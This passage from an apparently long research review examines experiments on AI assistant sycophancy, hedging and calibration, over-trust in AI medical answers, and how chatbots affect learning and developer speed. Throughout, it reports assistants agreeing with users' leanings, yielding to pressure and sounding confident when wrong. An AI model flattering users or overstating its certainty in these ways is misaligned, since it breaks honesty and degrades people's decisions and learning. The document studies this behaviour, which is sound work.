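Polarization here means the distance between the average choice of people who leaned one way and the average choice of people who leaned the other. It is measured in standard deviations because the tasks used different units (dollars, hours and percentages). Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the baseline assistant, the distance was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, with each group moving about 0.1 toward the other. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, the distance was only 0.03 smaller than without a chat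 (not significant).

The baseline was estimated to reduce polarization in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was statistically significant in only ten. The only borderline significant effect in the other direction was in a task that asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 academics in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would polarize choices. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that its sycophancy would counteract this.

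Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that even a biased adviser can tell people something they had not considered. Somebody who wants to send the stranger most of her money has probably already thought about generosity, but perhaps not about the risk of losing the money. The 38% of considerations that went against people's leanings may therefore have influenced them more than the 62% that supported them.

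Some of the tasks, such as the tax bill, have a correct answer, and people's errors on these tasks were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the baseline. This small gain counts against the idea that the chats merely made answers more random. The effect was also no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer, though it should have been if extra thinking time had caused it. If people had reacted against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic version should have brought choices closer together than the baseline did, but it left them further apart.

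The size of the main result is less certain than its direction. Three tasks offered only two answers, which left people who already leaned one way little room to move further in that direction. When the researchers measured people's certainty about their choices instead of the choices themselves, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13. Participants could also earn a bonus for engaged, on-topic conversation, so they may have listened more carefully than people normally do.

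In the tasks without a correct answer, it is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. A generous person who sends less after a chat has moved towards the other group, but only she can judge whether she is better off. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people also became more certain that they had chosen well, and infer that they found the chats informative. Greater certainty is poor evidence of this, because the more sycophantic version increased certainty more than the baseline did while reducing errors by less (a difference that was significant in only some analyses).

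Naveed and Fain gave 198 people a more everyday task: writing one email to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants drafted each email by themselves, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four personas, and revised it. The assistant was not allowed to rewrite the email for them. A separate model, which was not shown which persona had given the feedback, scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

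The drafts improved by 0.30 points on average. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their emails, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona, but final scores did not differ detectably between personas. The study can rule out only large differences, because the confidence intervals for the differences from the baseline reach up to 0.2 points, two thirds of the average improvement. Nearly two thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and they may have had little to learn from writing a complaint about headphones.

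### What the assistant is compared with

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that much of the research on sycophancy uses the wrong comparison. They note that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a critical one, so they could not say how either compares with making up one's mind without AI. This criticism of those experiments is fair, but it applies less to Rathje and colleagues, whose control group talked about pets. Naveed and Fain also had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the emails came from the feedback and how much from a second look.

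Conlon and Schwardmann's results depend heavily on the comparison. Their more sycophantic version had no significant effect on polarization compared with no chat, but it left people's choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart compared with the baseline. Someone could therefore accurately report from the same experiment that sycophancy polarizes or that it does not. The gun-control results also depend on the comparison. The validating chatbot moved attitudes by 2.68 points, but the difference would have been about five points if the researchers had compared it only with the questioning chatbot.

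The comparison with a neutral or ordinary assistant matters more for judging whether users' ratings lead companies astray, because companies are choosing which version to offer. The comparison with no AI is useful to a person deciding whether to consult the assistant at all. It also bears on the broader fear that assistants make people's judgment worse than it would otherwise be, and the results there are reassuring, at least for these thirty tasks.

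However, the choice of control group can't fully explain the conflicting results. Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme than a chat about pets did, while Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version did not make people more extreme than no chat at all. Neither control group discussed the topic being studied.

### Ordinary and instructed sycophancy

The results agree much better if we separate assistants behaving normally from those instructed to be sycophantic. Without such instructions, GPT-4o did not significantly increase political extremity, and the baseline assistant in the thirty tasks brought people's choices closer together. In both projects, instructing the assistant to take the user's side pushed people towards their existing view. This made people more extreme than the control group in the political experiments, but in the thirty tasks it only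 cancelled the moderating effect of the chat.

Both projects also traced the effect on people's views to the content of the conversation. In the thirty tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreement or flattery did. In the other project, one-sided facts changed political attitudes, while validation alone did not.

Between the baseline and the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose by 15 percentage points and the moderating effect shrank by 0.18, or about 0.012 per point. By a rough linear extrapolation, the assistant would start to polarize people's choices when about 80% of its considerations supported them. Rathje and colleagues' fact-giving sycophantic chatbot may well have been above that level, which would reconcile the two results. This is a guess, because only Conlon and Schwardmann counted considerations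 in this way.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies to check whether their baseline was typical. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. There was no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The test covered only the first reply to a prepared message, so it does not show how the models behave in a long conversation with an insistent user. Companies can also change an assistant's normal behaviour quickly, as OpenAI did with the update it withdrew in April 2025.

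Ordinary sycophancy also causes problems. Naveed and Fain's baseline gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time on one test, where an assistant that ignored that view would score about 50%. It gave in to pressure on TruthfulQA more often than the objective persona did. The participants in the thirty tasks mentioned a leaning at the start and had little reason to defend it. A user determined to hear that she is right may get a worse answer from the same assistant than they did.

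### Subjects people care about

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved, and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflict as signs of this. They looked for this pattern in their own data, but found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between subjective and objective ones. However, a moral task in this experiment meant something like dividing three dollars with a stranger, and participants had formed their leaning a minute earlier, so few people would feel insulted if an assistant questioned it.

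The other evidence does not fit the identity explanation neatly. Gun control is one of the American political questions most closely tied to identity, yet GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were. Strong sycophancy can also mislead people on questions that have little to do with identity, such as a data analysis. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices work on a problem-solving task with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain summarize the result as showing that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions.

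The subject probably matters, but the data don't yet show how much, because the studies that differ in subject also differ in the assistant, the comparison and the outcome.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer some indirect reassurance, because their participants did not favour using the assistant on the tasks where it polarized choices more. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather use a chat on that task or save it for a later one. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. This result comes from thirty laboratory tasks, though, and outside the laboratory people evidently do ask assistants about their quarrels.

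### How much agreement people want

All three teams also asked people what they thought of the assistants. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeing ones and chose to talk to them. Validation made the chatbots enjoyable, even though it had not changed anybody's opinion. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

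Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective persona lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The gap in the paper's title is that the persona that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers was also the one people liked least. But resistance and ratings were measured on different tasks. The ratings come from the opinion study, where the topics had no correct answers, so participants never chose between a correct answer and a flattering false one.

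The objective persona also had instructions to be direct, to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate dislike of its independence from dislike of its manner. Isley and colleagues found that people rate the same verdict more highly when it is worded more kindly, which suggests that manner could explain some of the gap.

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. In the thirty tasks, people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful than the baseline (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, and the choice between models mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points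 more useful than GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

There seems to be a ceiling on how much agreement people want, and ordinary assistants are already close to it. The five-point satisfaction scale could create the appearance of a ceiling, since a baseline score of 4.41 leaves little room to improve. But that can't explain the choice of chatbot, where only 65% of answers favoured keeping the same one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people preferred a sycophantic assistant to a neutral or challenging one, which also fits a ceiling because the alternatives lacked the validating phrases an ordinary assistant would have used. Extra agreement may not make an assistant more popular partly because people dislike obsequiousness, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that even uncritical agreement has mixed associations.

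The ceiling makes companies less likely to gain from making assistants ever more flattering, but the level people like best may not be the one that serves them best. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test an assistant less sycophantic than their baseline. By the same straight-line estimate as before, an assistant that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would have brought choices about 0.14 standard deviations closer together than the baseline did. It might also have reduced errors further, since the more sycophantic version reduced them less. If its users rated it the way Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective persona, a company guided by ratings would keep the baseline.

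## Do people rate confident answers above accurate ones?

An assistant can win approval by sounding sure or thorough, even when it doesn't agree with the user. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may be satisfied with a wrong answer because it reads as well as a right one.

### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, says "certain" every time and is right 70 times. Its calibration error is 30 percentage points, the gap between its 100% confidence and its 70% accuracy. If it said "I'm 70% sure" every time, the error would be zero, but the user still couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong. The assistant would help her more by saying it was 90% sure of 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 50% sure of the other 50, 25 of them right. It would still be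 calibrated and get 70 right, but she would know to check the less certain half, which contains 25 of the 30 errors.

Discrimination is researchers' term for this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The assistant that is always certain scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the one that sorts its answers into two halves scores about 0.74.

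*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from a model's text alone whether its answer is right. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also computed the probability that the model assigned to each answer. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore left out useful information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

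People also generally overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have been too trusting. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

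### Longer answers and firmer wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Other answers had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at spotting the wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Participants judged whether answers were right, not whether they liked them, so the experiment shows that longer explanations increase trust, but not that they raise ratings.

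*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how assertive wording affects people's judgments of text. Models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and hidden instructions made some of the texts more assertive and others more cautious. One group of online workers rated the quality of the texts and another marked errors. The researchers checked a sample to estimate the true error rates. The workers marking errors missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious texts.

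Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether assertive texts seem better or good texts seem more assertive. The cautious texts were also an extreme case. The model was instructed to be defensive and write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and it refused the request in 24% of them, compared with 3.5% of the ordinary ones. Ratings might fall much less for an assistant that mentions a real doubt in one sentence.

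Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same tendency in four public datasets in which raters chose between two answers. Hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" were slightly more common in the rejected answers (5.02%) than in the preferred ones (4.47%). Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In head-to-head comparisons, the raters preferred plain statements to both. So they seem to have disliked hedging without especially liking emphatic certainty.

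The differences are small, and the hedged answers may also have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to indicate their certainty on exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatically certain ones, so a rater who rejected hedged answers would often have rejected wrong ones. That is harder to argue for a more recent result, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared only wrong answers. The models that predict people's preferences during training all favoured the unhedged ones. This is indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that training on their ratings could make wrong answers more convincing.

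People also trust answers that are stated plainly, without emphasis. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI agent's answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" just as often, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. In effect, they treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Most answers from assistants may be unhedged, since only about 5% of those Zhou and colleagues collected in 2023 included any statement about certainty when the prompt didn't ask for one. This has probably not changed, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models still favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

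### Inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers notice bad medical advice. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians assessed GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. In one of three experiments, 96 lay people rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

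| Ratings by lay readers | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the less accurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers, but the differences were not significant. The more accurate AI answers scored highest on every measure, so readers didn't prefer inaccurate answers to accurate ones. But an average trust score of 4.06 out of 5 is high for advice that most of the physicians had doubts about.

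Confidence is probably not the main reason for these ratings. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor's answer began with a flat "No", while GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed. The AI answers were also no longer than the doctors', but readers found them easier to understand and may have taken clarity as a sign of quality. The comparison also favored GPT-3, because doctors usually write on such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best answers, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out.

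The accuracy labels are also questionable. An answer could count as less accurate if three of the physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so not every answer in that group was wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians assess all the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. Some of the answers labeled less accurate may therefore have been more accurate than their label implies, and the lay readers less gullible than the title suggests.

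GPT-3 is long out of date, and Shekar and colleagues accept that newer models may make fewer errors, but chatbots still make them. In The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, a researcher who had tested chatbots for the journal BMJ Open says some of the chatbots' advice would probably harm anyone who followed it.

### Whether hedges make people more accurate

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how hedges affect people's accuracy and their opinion of a system. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions right. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's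 not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

| Group | Correct answers | Gave the same answer as the system | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
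| No AI system | 74.2% | 58.4% | n/a | n/a |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, but people wanted to use the system less. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. The system was wrong half the time, so it is unsurprising that people with no AI did better than those who saw unhedged answers. On questions that the system got wrong, people who saw unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people with no AI. All four groups were about equally confident in their own answers, so participants seem not to have noticed how much the system's wording affected their performance.

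Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, the improvement doesn't show that people benefit from calibrated uncertainty. Instead, people became warier of an unreliable system. With a better system, the same random hedges could do harm. Among people who saw first-person hedges, accuracy was 8.4 points higher when a wrong answer was hedged (52.0% against 43.6%) and 3.0 points lower when a right answer was hedged (89.2% against 92.2%). If these differences held for a system that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower overall accuracy by about 2.7 points through the right answers and raise it by about 0.8 through the wrong ones. This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, and it may overstate the loss, because people who saw first-person hedges did no worse on the questions the system got right than people who saw no hedges.

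Hedges work much better when they mark the answers that users should doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game in which they won a point for relying on an AI agent's right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. When the agent sounded sure only of right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and after that the agent's confidence matched its accuracy. In the later rounds, this group chose correctly only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group whose agent had started by hedging five right answers. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests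 that confident mistakes harm users' later choices more than unnecessary hedges do.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed only on wrong answers, which a real assistant can't identify in advance, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. When the researchers hedged exactly the 36 wrong turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% to 74%, not significant). When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by about 16 percentage points for the wrong turns the model had flagged and about 18 for correct turns, and neither change was statistically significant. The experiment had too few turns to rule out a small benefit from the model's own hedges, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong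 ones.

Showing uncertainty can even increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when they saw its uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word). Showing uncertainty for the whole answer did not increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment thought the hedges were there to make the system seem thoughtful or protect its credibility. A user who finds a hedge reassuring may check the answer less.

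### When hedging costs approval

Hedging seems to lower approval when the assistant presents the doubt as its own, does so often, and gives the user nothing to do about it. First-person hedges on half of all answers made people less keen to use the system, and one participant called it "very non-committal". But these people rated the system as no less competent or honest than the others did, so they may have found the hedges unhelpful without thinking the system was bad. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce approval, but they didn't clearly improve accuracy either. A company choosing among Kim and colleagues' three versions by how much people wanted to use them would have had no reason to pick the one that led to the most correct answers.

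These drawbacks appeared in systems that hedged badly or at random. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where it happened to match, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model had a low probability of being right. In those judgments, people's trust tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not measure whether people liked these answers more or less.

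Even then, people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They knew an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and 13 of those who saw hedges said the system's uncertainty had led them to search. So a hedge can make people more accurate if they have another source and enough time to use it.

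Users may also need to find out whether hedges were justified in order to learn how to use them. The trivia players learned after every round whether they had chosen well, and they took about 20 rounds to learn to use the agent's wording almost perfectly. Someone who asks about two medicines may never learn whether the assistant was right to be unsure, in which case a cautious answer is less satisfying than a confident one.

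## Can people tell whether an assistant has helped them learn or work?

Researchers can measure the results of learning and paid work, such as exam marks and hours spent, so they can compare what people gained from an assistant with what they believed they had gained. This is seldom possible with advice about a family quarrel. In some of these comparisons, people were wrong even about whether the assistant had helped or harmed them. In others, they preferred the help that taught them most.

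### Effort and the feeling of learning

People misjudged their own learning before chatbots existed. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups, and each group had one lesson as a lecture and another as an active class. One lesson was on static equilibrium and the other on fluids. In the lecture, an experienced instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students tried the problems on the same handout in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions.

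After each lesson, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Their scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their ratings of their own learning were 0.56 lower.

Deslauriers and colleagues blame fluency, or how smoothly the material comes across. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who considered the instructor effective, by which they mostly meant clear and well organized, also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers accounted for students' views of the instructor, the type of lesson no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. Novices seem to rely on how easy a lesson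 felt because they have few other ways to judge what they learned, and an assistant that immediately supplies a complete, well-written solution makes a lesson feel very easy.

The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show what they remembered a month later. The instructors had also made the lectures as fluent as they could. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked active learning and felt they learned from it, but felt more positive about a highly polished lecture.

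Students do not always feel they learn less from active teaching. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in courses with little group activity said they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree and a year of medical school, may be better at judging their own learning.

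### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested whether chatbots cause a similar mismatch. The field experiment involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, one group practised with GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give students hints instead of answers. The third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All three groups later took an exam without any assistant.

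*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice results improved by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. In the exam, however, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hints and teacher input in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

These percentages are relative to the students without AI. A student who would score 30 out of 100 in practice and 50 in the exam without a chatbot would score about 44 in practice and 41 or 42 in the exam with GPT Base. With GPT Tutor, she would score about 68 in practice and about 50 in the exam. So the guarded tutor avoided the harm, but its large advantage in practice did not lead to a comparable gain in the exam.

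Bastani and colleagues found that students used the plain chatbot, GPT Base, as a crutch and learned less, but did not believe they had learned less than the others. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than students without AI, although they had not. Both beliefs are understandable, since the students had just watched their practice marks go up. Thumbs-up ratings collected during practice would have favoured both chatbots over the textbook, and only an exam without the assistant revealed that neither had improved learning.

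### Programmers learning a new tool

A programmer who runs a script before rating it knows whether it works, but not necessarily how much she learned by writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured this learning in an experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers. The research was done at Anthropic, but the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The participants all used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After reading short explanations of the concepts they needed, they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle the errors when a record is missing. Half of the participants could use an assistant that could see their code and produce a complete, correct solution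 on request. Everybody then took a 14-question quiz without AI that tested whether they could explain the library's concepts, read code and find errors in it.

According to Anthropic's summary, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The effect size was 0.74, close to the conventional mark for a large effect. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though the paper and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, both give the loss as 17%. AI users were not clearly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

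Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the people who had used AI into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
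| Started by themselves and gradually handed the work over | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked about concepts or asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Those who delegated everything finished fastest and learned little. But the 26 people were spread over six groups, so each group had only a handful, and participants chose how to use the assistant. The ones who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

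Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The same errors would make the work feel slower and more frustrating, much like the group problems in the physics class. The experiment exaggerates this conflict in one respect, because the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a reason to delegate. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the people who delegated would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

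Delegating may be the sensible choice for somebody who will never need Trio again, because she gets a working program and loses nothing she wanted. The rating misleads when she or her employer expects her to be able to check such code later. Denton and colleagues warn about this case, saying that using AI to bridge a skill gap one needs to close can create a false sense of competence.

### Tutors that students liked and learned from

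Students can also prefer the assistant that teaches them better. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in a Harvard physics course. Kestin and Miller had both worked on the earlier study of lectures, so they chose a demanding comparison, the kind of class in which students had learned more. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the result was shocking, and that the course was already "very, very well taught". Students also reported higher engagement and motivation with the tutor, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a later study that summarizes the trial.

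The tutor differed from a plain chatbot mainly because the researchers designed it to have students complete the reasoning steps themselves, as *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes, instead of just giving them the correct answer. GPT Tutor in Turkey used a similar idea. A plain assistant does the reasoning and gives the full answer unless the user asks it not to, because most people want a complete answer when they ask a question.

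Students' enjoyment of the extra work is close to what Deslauriers and colleagues had expected, though it may seem to contradict the physics-class results. They suggested that nearly all students would prefer a week with an expert private tutor to their usual lectures, even though it would be a big change and make them work. If so, students in the active classes disliked the interruptions and the worry that nobody would correct their mistakes more than they disliked the thinking itself. A tutor can remove much of that frustration by giving immediate feedback on each step, while still leaving the reasoning to the student.

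The trial compared the tutor with a class, not with a plain chatbot, so it doesn't show which of two assistants students would have rated higher. The researchers recommend using such tutors to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problems and group work. It is unclear whether the advantage would last through a whole course, or appear among students who have less practice at studying alone.

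*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a purpose-built learning environment with a plain assistant. People who used the environment gained more on a test immediately afterwards (d = 0.56, confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05), though the true advantage could be negligible or very large. The advantage over a language model set up as a teacher was smaller (d = 0.34), and the confidence interval included zero. Setting a model up to teach may therefore achieve part of what the more elaborate design does.

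### Guessing one's own score

People can also misjudge how well they did on a task they have just finished. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, an experiment that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites, Fernandes and colleagues found that people did better with AI help but overestimated their scores. An error like this would inflate ratings even if the assistant didn't flatter its users, since people who think they got nearly everything right have good reason to be satisfied.

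One experiment is weak evidence that AI generally makes people overconfident about their own performance. Even without AI, people tend to overestimate their results on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, so whether they are overconfident may depend on how hard the test is.

Sycophancy may make such errors harder to detect. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, novices debugged a machine-learning program with the help of a chatbot. Those with the highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did poorly, but most users said they had not noticed its sycophancy. If a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong diagnosis, she gets no signal to look elsewhere until the fix fails, and even then she may blame the program or herself before the advice.

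These novices might be expected to judge badly, since better-prepared students in the physics classes judged their own learning more accurately. An expert working on her own project should do better.

### Experienced developers and their speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or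 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on the 246 tasks by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who had read a detailed description of the study predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers could estimate time fairly well in general. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made. To judge that, they needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it. Even experts in programming or mathematics lack that comparison, because a developer does each task only once and a student sits the exam only once, after one history of practice. Separating the effect of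 the tool from the difficulty of the work takes many tasks and random assignment.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the assistant, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues regard the evidence on this as unclear, but reduced effort could partly explain why developers misjudged their speed, if people mistake easier work for faster work. If AI did reduce effort, a favourable rating would be right about something the developers cared about, though not about their speed.

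This well-known slowdown is far from certain. Its 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39%, and the times come from the developers' own records, though the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that an assistant had little to add. Assistants slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues caution that their results are consistent with large gains on small, new projects or in unfamiliar code.

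### Newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second study to see whether newer tools would change the result. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first study. For these 10, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

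Even so, METR (2026) calls these data very weak evidence for the size of any change, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true saving is likely larger than its estimates. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

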